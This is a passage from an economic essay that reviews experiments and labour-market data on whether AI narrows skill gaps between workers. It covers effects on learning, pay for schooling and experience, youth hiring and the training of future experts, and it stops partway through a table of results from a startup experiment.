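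*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 758 consultants at BCG. Each consultant first did a task without AI so the researchers could rank them. About half then developed a new shoe for a niche market in 18 steps, from brainstorming to a press release, and three people graded each answer from 1 to 10. Consultants without AI averaged 4.4, those with OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 5.7, and those who also got brief training in using it averaged 5.9. The consultants with AI completed 12 percent more of the steps and worked 25 percent faster.

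Among the consultants with AI, those who ranked in the bottom half on the first task improved by about 43 percent on the second, and those in the top half by 17 percent. These figures probably exaggerate how much AI narrowed the gap. Someone who ranks low on a single task has often just had a bad day and will do better next time anyway, while someone who ranks high will tend to slip. In this experiment, after allowing for who had AI, a consultant who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second. Much of the gap between the two halves would probably have closed without AI.

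Other early experiments found a similar pattern. When Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals ChatGPT for writing tasks, the quality of their work rose by 0.45 standard deviations, and weaker writers gained more. In three experiments covering 4,867 software developers, an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, with larger gains for less experienced developers. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. The weakest students gained the most in quality.

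An employer or a law school had selected the people in each of these groups for similar ability. To compare people who would rarely end up in the same job, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. The less educated group had finished high school but less than half of any further degree, and the more educated group had finished more than half of one. Each person received an email from an imaginary boss, used several documents to work out what was going wrong in the business, and wrote a reply proposing a solution. A randomly selected group could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

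The table gives average scores in SD, counting from the average of the less educated people without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Gap | 0.548 | 0.139 |

An AI assistant closed three quarters of the gap between more and less educated people. Less educated people with the assistant did far better than more educated people without it. When both groups had the assistant, the more educated kept a small lead, perhaps because they tended to give it more structured instructions.

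### Other studies favored the skilled

*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán, 2024) found instead that stronger students gained significantly more from AI than weaker ones in a debating competition. The three-day experiment involved 142 students of law, economics and business, according to Esade's *Can generative AI increase inequalities in the workplace?* A random group of them could use AI to prepare for one-on-one debates. AI can supply arguments beforehand, but debaters have to answer an opponent's unexpected replies on their own.

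Cruces and colleagues report a similar result in Kenya, where an AI adviser had no significant effect on business owners' revenues and profits on average. But it helped owners who had been doing well and hurt those who had been doing badly.

The evidence from programming is harder to interpret. Cursor is a program for writing code, with an AI agent that can change software from plain instructions. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied it at 1,000 organizations, which merged 39 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program) after the agent arrived. The website Plushcap reports that experienced programmers were more likely to plan before coding, and that programmers accepted the agent's code at a 6 percent higher rate for each standard deviation of experience.

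This is weak evidence that seniors gain more. The 39 percent is an average for whole organizations, so it doesn't show whether senior or junior programmers did the extra work. Experienced programmers might accept more code because they give better instructions, or because they check it less carefully. Cruces and colleagues cite another study, of more than 160,000 developers, in which the gains went mainly to the experienced. But those developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and experienced programmers who take it up early may differ from other programmers in many ways.

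In a 2025 experiment, METR had 16 experienced developers fix real problems in large programs, with AI tools for some problems but not others. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterward believed it had made them 20 percent faster, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* The models they used are now far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. Their misjudgment is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

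In 2026 Google studied who uses AI by analyzing 15 million anonymized interactions with its Gemini models. LeadDev's *What 15 million Gemini conversations tell us about AI at work* (2026) describes two possible scenarios from the study. In the "catch-up" scenario, AI spreads widely and less experienced workers close the gap. In the "runaway" scenario, people who already have an advantage use AI most and pull further ahead. Google's researchers think the runaway scenario may be happening now. Programmers, lawyers and managers made up a larger share of Gemini use than of the workforce. Even in occupations with meaningful use, people typically used it for only 21 percent of the tasks.

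Google's data leave out paid business versions of Gemini, where much professional work happens, and they count conversations without measuring what people produced. The data may show that lawyers use AI more than cleaners do, but new lawyers could still gain more from each use than experienced ones.

### Who catches the AI's mistakes

Differences in the AI's reliability alone could produce much of this disagreement, even if the people were the same in every study. Suppose Ledger's trainee, working alone, gets 60 of every 100 claims right, and a founder gets 80. With AI, each starts from the system's answer and keeps it if it is right. When it is wrong, the trainee corrects it 10 percent of the time and the founder 70 percent.

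| How often the AI is right | Trainee gets right | Founder gets right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 50% | 55 | 85 | 30 |
| 80% | 82 | 94 | 12 |
| 95% | 95.5 | 98.5 | 3 |

When the AI is wrong half the time, the trainee does worse with it and the founder does better, as in Kenya. When it is wrong 20 percent of the time, both do better and the trainee improves more, as in customer support. When both use AI, the gap between them is the share of answers the AI gets wrong multiplied by the difference in the share of those mistakes that each person corrects. In this example, AI widens the gap if it is wrong more than a third of the time and narrows it if it is wrong less often.

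As the AI improves, the gap in this example rises and then falls, whereas Agrawal and colleagues predict that it will fall and then rise. The example leaves out their reason for the later rise, which is that some people see more things worth doing with a good tool. It also assumes that both people keep doing the same work. If better AI leads the founder to take on harder claims, where the AI makes more mistakes, her advantage may last longer.

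Even experts miss AI's mistakes, as the other half of the BCG experiment showed. These consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to get it wrong if someone just pasted in the materials. About 84 percent of the consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with 71 percent of those with GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who had also received the training. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. Still, the trained group got the highest marks for coherence, which would make its mistakes harder for a client to notice.

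Some tasks also have no clear mistake to catch. Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveling Up or Leveling Down?*, argue that earlier experiments used well-defined tasks, while their own gave business students an ill-defined one. That may help explain why studies disagree, but a vague task doesn't always favor high performers. In a comment on Lichtinger's essay, a researcher described an experiment in which the gap narrowed because low performers improved and high performers got worse. The suggested reason was that people who know nothing benefit from any information, while people who already have ideas must reconcile them with a lot of new information.

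### What happens when people do different work

Lichtinger's main objection is that the experiments in which AI seemed to narrow the gap all gave everyone the same task. In a law firm, new associates draft memos while partners advise clients and plan strategy. Suppose ten associates write 100 memos a month between them, and AI lets each write 50 percent more. An experiment on memo writing would show associates catching up with partners, who already wrote good memos quickly. But the firm now needs only seven associates to write its 100 memos. Unless clients want more memos, three associates may lose their jobs, and no experiment that just gives people AI and measures their output would show this.

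The same problem affects comparisons between occupations. If AI makes lawyers much more productive and does little for cleaners, pay could become more unequal even if differences in productivity among lawyers shrink. Cruces and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing people with different schooling, but they also gave everyone the same email to answer.

These omissions don't all point toward more inequality. AI may let less educated people into office jobs that used to be closed to them, which would hold down pay in those jobs. As Lichtinger notes, nobody yet knows whether this effect or the gain in productivity will be larger. The experiments are good evidence about who does a given task better with AI, but much weaker evidence about pay or who gets hired. There are already signs of fewer entry-level jobs.

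### Performance with AI and skill without it

Experiments so far have mostly measured the performance gap, which is the difference in how well people perform while working with AI. Measuring the skill gap requires testing the same people without AI.

Patent law is a good place to study whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts. A patent's claims are the sentences that define what it protects, and one careless word can shrink that protection. Patent lawyers call words like "must" and "essential" "patent profanity" because they can limit a claim unnecessarily. Lawyers usually learn to avoid such mistakes by drafting under a senior colleague for several years. If AI does much of the drafting, a junior lawyer may get less of that practice, or may learn faster because she sees more good examples.

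Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, tested whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts in a three-month trial. Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, describes the design in detail for an audience of Korean programmers. The researchers invited 24 American law firms that regularly did patent work for Google, and 11 took part. The firms nominated 156 lawyers, of whom 133 signed up. The researchers randomly assigned an AI tool to 90 of them, drawing within each firm and balancing the groups by experience. The other 43 worked as before and got the tool after the trial.

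The tool was InFlow, an unreleased writing assistant from Google. It could rewrite a selected passage, insert text where the lawyer wanted it, comment on a draft as an editor or expert would, and search a document for inconsistencies. The lawyers could use it in their daily work for three months, and Google paid them their usual contract rates for time spent on three test tasks.

| Test | Who could use AI | Finished, group without the tool | Finished, group with the tool |
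|---|---|---|---|
| Draft part of a patent, after about 10 days | The group with the tool | 35 | 70 |
| Draft part of a patent for a harder invention, after about 90 days | The group with the tool | 31 | 67 |
| Correct a draft full of errors, after about 90 days | Nobody | 29 | 62 |

For the drafting tasks, the lawyers received an inventor's notes and drawings for a made-up invention. For the correction task, they marked up a flawed draft, as a senior lawyer does when reviewing a colleague's work, and commented on its strengths and weaknesses.

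Six lawyers at a separate firm graded the work, with two scoring each piece, and didn't know who had used AI. They gave marks from 1 to 5 for how well the patent would hold up in court, how accurately it described the invention, how broad and flexible its claims were, how complete it was and how clearly it read. The two graders' marks correlated at only 0.47 to 0.59, so experts often disagreed about what a good patent looks like.

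### What the patent lawyers learned

Lawyers' drafts scored 0.34 standard deviations higher with AI after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90 days. The 10-day gain would move a typical lawyer up about 10 places in a ranking of 100 lawyers working without AI. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than senior lawyers, so AI narrowed the performance gap, as it had in the early experiments.

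On the correction task, however, seniors who had used AI for three months scored 0.45 SD higher than seniors who hadn't, even though nobody could use it during the test. Juniors who had used AI did no better on average than other juniors. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* describes their scores as splitting, with more strong results and more weak ones.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the 'China shock' tackles Gen Z's AI paradox* that Autor told Fortune AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". He explained that only lawyers who already had a good mental model of the work could use AI to improve their own skills. A senior lawyer who sees the tool suggest a broader claim may understand why it is better and remember the idea, while a junior may accept the same suggestion because it reads well.

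This explanation is plausible, but the trial supports it only weakly. Only 24 juniors finished the correction task, seven of them in the group without AI. A rough calculation from those numbers gives a margin of error of about 0.9 SD in either direction on the juniors' average gain, so the trial would probably have missed a gain or loss as large as the seniors' gain. For the 67 seniors, the margin is about 0.5 SD, slightly more than their measured gain. Adjusting for differences between firms may make both estimates more precise. But the claim that AI teaches seniors and not juniors depends on the difference between the two groups, which is less certain than either group's result.

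It is also unclear what the seniors learned. AI wrote the flawed draft in the correction task, and lawyers who had used an AI tool for three months had already seen many of its typical mistakes. Some may have become better at spotting those mistakes in particular. That skill is valuable if AI writes most first drafts from now on, but it isn't quite the same as better judgment about patents. A draft by a human junior would have been a useful comparison.

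The plan registered in advance in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) allowed for up to 350 participants, but only 133 lawyers took part. The plan also had them correct drafts in both rounds of testing. They corrected one only after 90 days, so nobody knows how each lawyer would have scored at the start. Of the 133, 42 did not finish. They dropped out at almost the same rate in both groups, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people may have left each group.

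Google had a large role in the study. Autor is a visiting fellow there, and his six co-authors are Google employees. Lichtenberg reports that Google conducted the study and paid its direct costs, though the company describes it as independent research by Autor. Google's lawyers helped write the grading criteria. The registered plan made the AI group twice the size of the other, partly because of Google's goals for gaining users. Google had more to gain from finding that its tool improves drafts than from finding that it taught junior lawyers nothing, so the independent graders matter most for the result on drafts.

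The tool is also old by now, since even after Google updated it during the trial, it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. By October 2026, current and former lawyers at Google and Meta said experienced attorneys often preferred AI-written patents to human-written ones in blind tests, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. A better tool would probably narrow the performance gap further. Its effect on learning is harder to predict, because juniors who find fewer mistakes get less practice correcting them.

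### Consultants who borrowed a skill

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, asked 573 BCG consultants to do data science. The consultants were experts in other work, and most said they had never written code. One group had ChatGPT and 20 minutes of training in using it. The other got the same amount of training in using Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Each person then tried two of three tasks, with 90 minutes per task. The researchers had chosen tasks that ChatGPT could help with but couldn't solve alone.

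On a scale that compared everyone with professional data scientists, the ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher than the other group in coding, 20 points higher in statistics and 17 points higher in making predictions from data. ChatGPT users who already knew some coding did as well as the data scientists, who worked without AI, in coding and statistics, but were still far behind them in prediction.

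Afterward, both groups answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the people who had used it knew more. They compare AI to an exoskeleton, which lets the wearer lift heavy things but leaves her no stronger when she takes it off. The consultants who had used ChatGPT were also worse at guessing which problems it could solve. That may be more worrying, because a person who overrates the tool will check it too little.

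Few people learn much data science in an afternoon, so the test was unlikely to find a large gain in knowledge. The full trial also involved 986 people, but the comparison with data scientists covers only the 487 who handed in their work. Even so, performance improved greatly while any gain in knowledge was too small to detect, so a manager who judged these consultants by their work with ChatGPT would have badly overestimated what they knew.

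### Whether AI harms learning

Other researchers have found people doing worse after using AI. UT Austin's *AI & Our Work* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 52 junior software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner but scored 17 percentage points lower on a later test. Engineers who asked the AI to explain ideas, or questioned the code it gave them, did as well as those who had coded by hand. But they chose to use it this way, so they may have been more curious or able to begin with.

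*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized experiments with 1,222 people, including tests of arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who had AI for about ten minutes and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Ten minutes is too short for anyone to forget arithmetic. Liu and colleagues think people come to expect immediate answers and lose patience, which could still slow their learning if it happened every day.

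Cruces and colleagues found no such harm in Argentina. As soon as participants answered the boss's email, they lost access to the assistant and had to explain the cause of the problem and answer questions about the documents. Among less educated people, those who had used AI scored 0.17 SD higher on this follow-up than those who hadn't. More educated people scored about the same whether or not they had used it. The less educated AI users were still 0.20 SD behind the more educated. But the questions were about the problem they had just solved, so they may have scored well only because they remembered the AI's answer.

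In a short trial of legal work at the University of Minnesota, people who used AI throughout did better than people who got it only at the end, according to Midwest Frontier AI. This suggests that using AI earlier did no harm, but because both groups had it at the end, the trial doesn't show what either could have done without it.

| Study | While using AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues, senior lawyers | Better drafts | 0.45 SD better |
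| Autor and colleagues, junior lawyers | Better drafts, by a larger margin | No better on average |
| Wiles and colleagues | 17 to 49 points better | No detectable gain |
| Cruces and colleagues, less educated | 1.24 SD better | 0.17 SD better |
| Cruces and colleagues, more educated | 0.83 SD better | About the same |
| Anthropic's junior engineers | About two minutes faster | 17 points worse |
| Liu and colleagues | Better | Worse, and quicker to give up |

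In every row, people gained more while using AI than they kept afterward, except perhaps among the senior lawyers. The tests differ too much to average. Some measured what people remembered an hour later, and only the patent trial lasted long enough for anyone to develop professional judgment. None followed a beginner for the several years it takes to become an expert. An essay from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, argues that today's gains from AI depend on experts who trained before it arrived, and that too few people are now getting the practice needed to replace them.

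### What a gap in skill costs

Even if AI is always available, workers' own skill matters because it determines how many of the AI's mistakes they catch. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that patent lawyers, for example, remain responsible for checking what they file.

How much an employer will pay for that skill depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much a mistake costs. Suppose that after a year with the system, Ledger's founder corrects 80 percent of its mistakes and the trainee still corrects only 10 percent. If the AI gets 5 of every 100 claims wrong, the founder prevents 3.5 more mistakes per 100 claims than the trainee does. If each mistake means resubmitting a form at a cost of $20, her better judgment is worth $70 per 100 claims, and the hospital may be happy with the trainee. If each mistake leads to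 a $10,000 penalty, her judgment is worth $35,000 per 100 claims.

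## What employers now pay for: schooling, experience and first jobs

If hospitals value the founders' judgment more now that AI does the routine claims, they should be paying more for it. Pay surveys record how long people went to school and roughly how long they have been working, though they don't measure judgment. Schooling is a rough guide to how much codified knowledge someone has, and years of work to how much tacit knowledge. So economists can check whether employers have changed what they pay for each since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

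### Why AI might devalue schooling but not practice

In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) model a worker's output as depending on two kinds of knowledge: codified knowledge, which comes from school and AI, and practice-based knowledge, which comes only from her own experience. Because AI has already greatly increased the codified knowledge she can draw on, an extra year of schooling makes less difference than it used to.

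In one version of their formula, output is 2*ZT*/(*Z* + *T*). A worker with 10 units of each kind of knowledge then produces 10.

| | Output | Gain from 2 more units of schooling | Gain from 2 more units of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 9% | 9% |
| AI adds 20 units of codified knowledge | 15 | 2% | 14% |

AI makes everyone in this example more productive, including the better educated. But two extra units from school now put a worker only 2 percent ahead of her colleagues.

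In the model, AI lowers the return to schooling as long as its codified knowledge can replace the worker's own, regardless of how codified knowledge combines with knowledge gained through practice. AI raises the return to practice only if the two kinds of knowledge are complements. If employers could easily substitute one for the other, AI would lower the return to practice too.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues also allow for some experience becoming outdated. Someone who spent years learning the quirks of an old claims program loses that advantage once AI operates the program. People learn fastest in their first years of work, so the gain from complementarity should be largest then, and the loss from outdated routines may outweigh it later. This addition is realistic, but it makes the model harder to refute, because either a rise or a fall late in a career would fit it.

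### Pay in exposed occupations since ChatGPT

Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested the model on about 316,000 pay records from the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey, covering January 2018 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much AI's abilities overlap with those the job requires, using an index built before ChatGPT. The most exposed quarter includes software developers, accountants and lawyers. The least exposed quarter includes truck drivers, waiters and construction laborers. They measured how the returns to schooling and experience changed after November 2022 in the most exposed quarter, then subtracted the change in the least exposed quarter.

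Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling in the exposed occupations was associated with 7.8 percent more pay (7.5 log points). That return then fell to about 7.2 percent, a drop of 0.55 log points relative to the other occupations. In the least exposed occupations, it stayed at 1.7 percent.

Suppose two people in the same exposed occupation differ only in that one has four more years of schooling. If the less educated one earns $30 an hour, the other would have earned about $40.50 before and $39.60 after. The return to schooling can fall like this even when average pay rises. If their pay went from $30 and $40.50 to $33 and $43.50, the more educated person's premium would still fall from 35% to about 32%.

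The return to one more year of experience rose by 0.26 log points, or about 8 cents an hour on a $30 wage, for people three years out of school. It did not measurably change for people fifteen years out, and it fell by 0.12 log points for people twenty-five years out. The change turns negative at about 18 years, or later in more flexible versions of the calculation.

These effects are small, and the schooling result depends on how the best-paid workers' earnings are estimated. The Census Bureau doesn't release those workers' exact earnings, and nearly all of them are in exposed occupations. Levy Yeyati and colleagues inferred the missing part from the pattern in everyone else's pay. When they instead used the averages that the bureau now substitutes, the fall in the return to schooling shrank from 0.55 to 0.09 log points, which could easily be zero.

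They call this check intentionally harsh because it gives every top earner in a month the same pay regardless of schooling. When they applied one cap to all the years, the fall was 0.53. That is a reasonable defense, but E. Absawy used the same survey in a 2026 working paper and found that the premium for education had risen. I would want to see the result in data that include top salaries before relying on it.

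There are also reasons to doubt that AI is the cause. The return to schooling was 0.91 log points lower in the first year after ChatGPT's release, when most employers had done little with AI, and the drop did not grow steadily afterward. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also found a fall of 0.49 when they compared the second-lowest quarter of occupations with the lowest, where AI should have mattered much less. This suggests that something other than AI can produce a fall of that size. It doesn't refute the main result, because the gap in this comparison had already been narrowing before ChatGPT, while the gap in the main comparison had been steady.

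The experience result holds in the check on top earners. But with a different index of AI exposure, the early-career rise is only 0.06 log points and could be zero. The late-career decline still appears with that index, though there are hints in the main data that it began before ChatGPT.

A study of Beijing also suggests that education now adds less to pay where AI can do more. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, analyzed 5 million job postings from 2018 to 2024. After ChatGPT's release, average advertised pay fell by about 13 percent for each standard deviation increase in a neighborhood's earlier exposure to AI. Any extra pay associated with exposure also shrank as the workforce's education level rose.

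A 13 percent fall in so short a time seems too large for AI alone to have caused. The most exposed neighborhoods are full of technology and finance firms, and Beijing had been through a regulatory crackdown on technology companies, the pandemic and a property slump. He and colleagues controlled for all three, but doing so completely is hard when they affected the same few districts.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

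The evidence on jobs is stronger than the evidence on pay. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined the records of ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms.

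In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used a simpler measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, this shortfall was 15 percent.

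Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than pushing more of them out. Young workers' losses were concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude. Where people mostly use it as a helper, employment of young workers held steady or grew. Occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge added mid-career and senior workers faster than others did, as advocates of expertise would expect.

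French employers seem to have responded similarly. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Fewer permanent contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively is not clearly different from employment elsewhere. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop in hiring at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

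Results differ by country and dataset. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to government records and found no decline in young people's employment due to their workplaces adopting AI. In the United States, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points from 2022 to 2024 in ADP's records, but by only 2 points in a large Census survey. The survey estimate is uncertain enough that the true gap could be zero.

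The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. Most of the difference between them comes from education, health and public administration. So there is good evidence of a problem for young people in typical office industries, but 19 percent is probably too high for the whole country.

### How early experience can pay more when fewer people get it

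The first years of experience now add more to pay, even though fewer young people get the jobs that provide it. The return to early experience depends on the difference in pay between newcomers and people with a few years' practice, so it can rise because newcomers earn less.

Estimates by Levy Yeyati and colleagues imply that someone in an exposed occupation with 16 years of schooling and 15 years of experience earned about 3 percent less than they would have if pay there had moved in line with pay in the least exposed occupations. Their formula also gives figures for other career stages.

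| Years since leaving school | Change in what one more year adds | Change in pay, with 16 years of schooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.31% | −6% |
| 3 | +0.26% | −5% |
| 15 | +0.05% (could be zero) | −3% |
| 25 | −0.12% | −3% |

Newcomers lost the most, so pay now rises more steeply with experience. This may be because AI can do much of what a graduate does in her first year but not what she could do by her fourth, which would lead employers to hire fewer first-year workers and offer them less. Hiring fewer people in 2023 also leaves fewer with three years' experience in 2026, which could raise the pay of those who were hired.

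ADP's records only partly support this explanation, because they show the fall in hiring but no clear link between exposure to AI and young recruits' starting pay. Employers may find it easier to leave a post empty than to offer less than they paid last year's graduates. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI. So it's still uncertain whether newcomers' pay has fallen as well as their chances of getting hired.

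A higher return to early experience doesn't necessarily mean that a student's own prospects have improved. The return measures how much three years in the job would add to her pay if she were hired. Suppose those years now add $7 an hour instead of $6, but her chance of getting the job has dropped from 50 to 40 percent. Her expected gain has then fallen from $3.00 to $2.80 an hour.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and choosier employers

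When Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published their findings, economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. When borrowing is expensive, firms put off expansion, which first hurts people they haven't hired yet.

Interest rates don't seem to be the whole explanation. They should have reduced young people's employment most in rate-sensitive occupations, but those tend to be jobs like construction, which AI barely affects. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 17.9 percentage points, or 17.8 after Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for sensitivity to rates. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilized and begun to fall. The adjustment isn't conclusive, because it uses a measure from before 2020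 that mostly reflects how rates affect makers of physical goods. It could miss their effect on a software company that depends on investors.

Firms hired too many people during the pandemic and later cut back, by one account, but this can explain only part of the decline for young workers in exposed occupations. These occupations boomed in 2020, gaining about 13 percentage points on other occupations for young workers, and have since lost about 30. By November 2022 they had lost the first 13 and were roughly back to their position before the pandemic. Over-hiring doesn't explain the 17 points they lost after that. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also makes little difference.

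Education is harder to rule out. Exposed occupations employ far more graduates, and comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap from 18 points to 9. If graduates who studied during the pandemic learned less, employers might avoid them for reasons unrelated to AI, and 9 points would be the better estimate of AI's effect. But if AI replaces the codified knowledge that graduates learned at college, this comparison removes part of that effect, and 18 would be closer. Remote work is also hard to separate from AI, because, as Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out, the jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate.

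Recessions can produce much the same pattern without AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses employers' records from 21 states to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44. It sorts industries by their exposure to today's AI and applies the same sorting to two earlier recessions and their aftermaths.

| Change in employment | 2001 recession | 2008–09 recession | 2022 to 2025 |
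|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Extra loss for the young in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The bottom row shows how far exposed industries fell behind for each age group. Young workers' loss since 2022 is about as large as in the two recessions, so young people in these industries seem vulnerable whenever employers become cautious. This time is unusual because older workers in exposed industries have not lost jobs and there was no recession. In periods without a recession between 2004 and 2019, nearly all the changes in the bottom row were between −8 and +9 percent. Still, Meng and Chen conclude that they can't use their data to attribute the decline to AI or to rule out interest rates as a cause.

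Employers may also have become choosier, which could distort estimates of how much more they pay for experience. Suppose newcomers average $25 an hour and people with five years' experience average $30. If a firm starts hiring only the stronger half of newcomers, who earn $28, the difference shrinks from $5 to $2, even though the firm pays each person what it would have paid before. If it instead hires as before but keeps only the stronger half, who earn $33 by their fifth year, the difference grows to $8.

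Levy Yeyati and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of selection could account for part of the rise in the return to early experience. ADP's records suggest that hiring tightened, which would at first hide a rise rather than create one. But by 2026 the people hired most selectively in 2023 had three years' experience, so selection could make the rise look either larger or smaller than it was. Following the same people over time would help separate a change in pay from a change in who gets hired.

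### Who will train the next experts

Ledger's founders became experts by running a billing office, where new staff traditionally start with simple claims. A trainee's work on these claims pays for part of her training. Suppose this work is worth $55,000 a year to Ledger, and teaching her takes $10,000 of a founder's time. Then AI starts doing the same claims for $5,000.

| | Before AI | With AI |
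|---|---|---|
| Value of the trainee's simple claims | $55,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of teaching her | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Most Ledger can pay without losing money | $45,000 | −$5,000 |

She would now have to pay Ledger $5,000 a year to work there. Ledger could train her at a loss and hope to profit once she is an expert. But Dash, having spent nothing on her training, could then hire her away at an expert's full salary. Garicano calls this "the AI Becker problem", after the economist Gary Becker, who studied why firms are reluctant to pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere.

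In 2025, Garicano and Luis Rayo published a theory of when apprenticeships remain viable with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it to support the idea that AI may be automating the easily checked work that used to justify hiring juniors, while making experienced staff more productive. That higher productivity could preserve some training by making it more rewarding to become an expert. If the trainee could earn $40,000 a year elsewhere, three years at Ledger would cost her $135,000 in lost pay and fees. If expertise then raised her pay by $15,000 a year, she would recover the cost in nine years. That may be a good investment, but few 22-year-olds could borrow the money for it.

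Firms and governments can work around this. People already pay universities to teach them, and a firm could lend a trainee the cost of her training and forgive the loan if she stays. A hospital that will need billing experts in ten years could subsidize training places at Ledger now. AI could also make teaching cheaper, though in the patent-drafting trial only senior lawyers measurably improved their skills by using it.

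Even if firms keep hiring juniors, the juniors may learn less. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe a model by Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level work slows the transfer of tacit knowledge from experts to novices and raises current experts' incomes relative to those of novices. Current experts, who are best placed to notice the problem, may therefore benefit from it for years. In another model, by Z. Cai, workers who use AI produce more right away but can build skill more slowly because they get less practice.

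If the number of young people entering exposed occupations stayed 19 percent lower, and those who entered left at the usual rate, about a fifth fewer people would have ten years' experience by the mid-2030s. Some may enter later than planned, which would reduce the shortfall. Employers would notice it only if they still needed that many experts. A firm that expects AI to do the experts' work by then has little reason to train anyone now.

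## Whether firms that iterate faster win, and keep winning

To judge whether Dash's daily releases will beat Ledger's monthly ones, we need evidence about firms rather than about wages and hiring, ideally from firms that have the same AI and use it differently. The best evidence so far comes from an experiment with 515 startups that began in September 2025.

### What the founders were taught

For *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) ran the experiment in an online founder program at the business school INSEAD. The typical startup had four people. According to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, every startup received about $25,000 in credits for AI and other tools, plus a three-hour technical class each week. The researchers randomly divided the startups into two groups that differed mainly in a one-hour weekly workshop.

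The control group studied standard advice for founders, including how to describe an ideal customer and test ideas before building them. The treated group studied startups that had reorganized their work around AI. At Gamma, which makes presentation software, one product manager could release features that used to take a whole team. Ryz Labs gave the same product description to several AI coding tools, built three versions at once, and rebuilt the best one during a call with users. FazeShift automated an eight-step process for collecting payments in which clerks had copied data between programs. Ranger sold manual software testing until its founder knew which steps were routine, then automated those steps.

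Buteau reports in *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that the researchers followed 255 treated firms and 260 control firms for ten weeks.

| Outcome | Treated firms compared with control firms |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 8.8 instead of 6.1 (44% more) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of launching a product | 4.7 percentage points higher |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 11 percentage points higher (18% more likely) |
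| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less, or about $220,000 |
| Demand for labor | No change |

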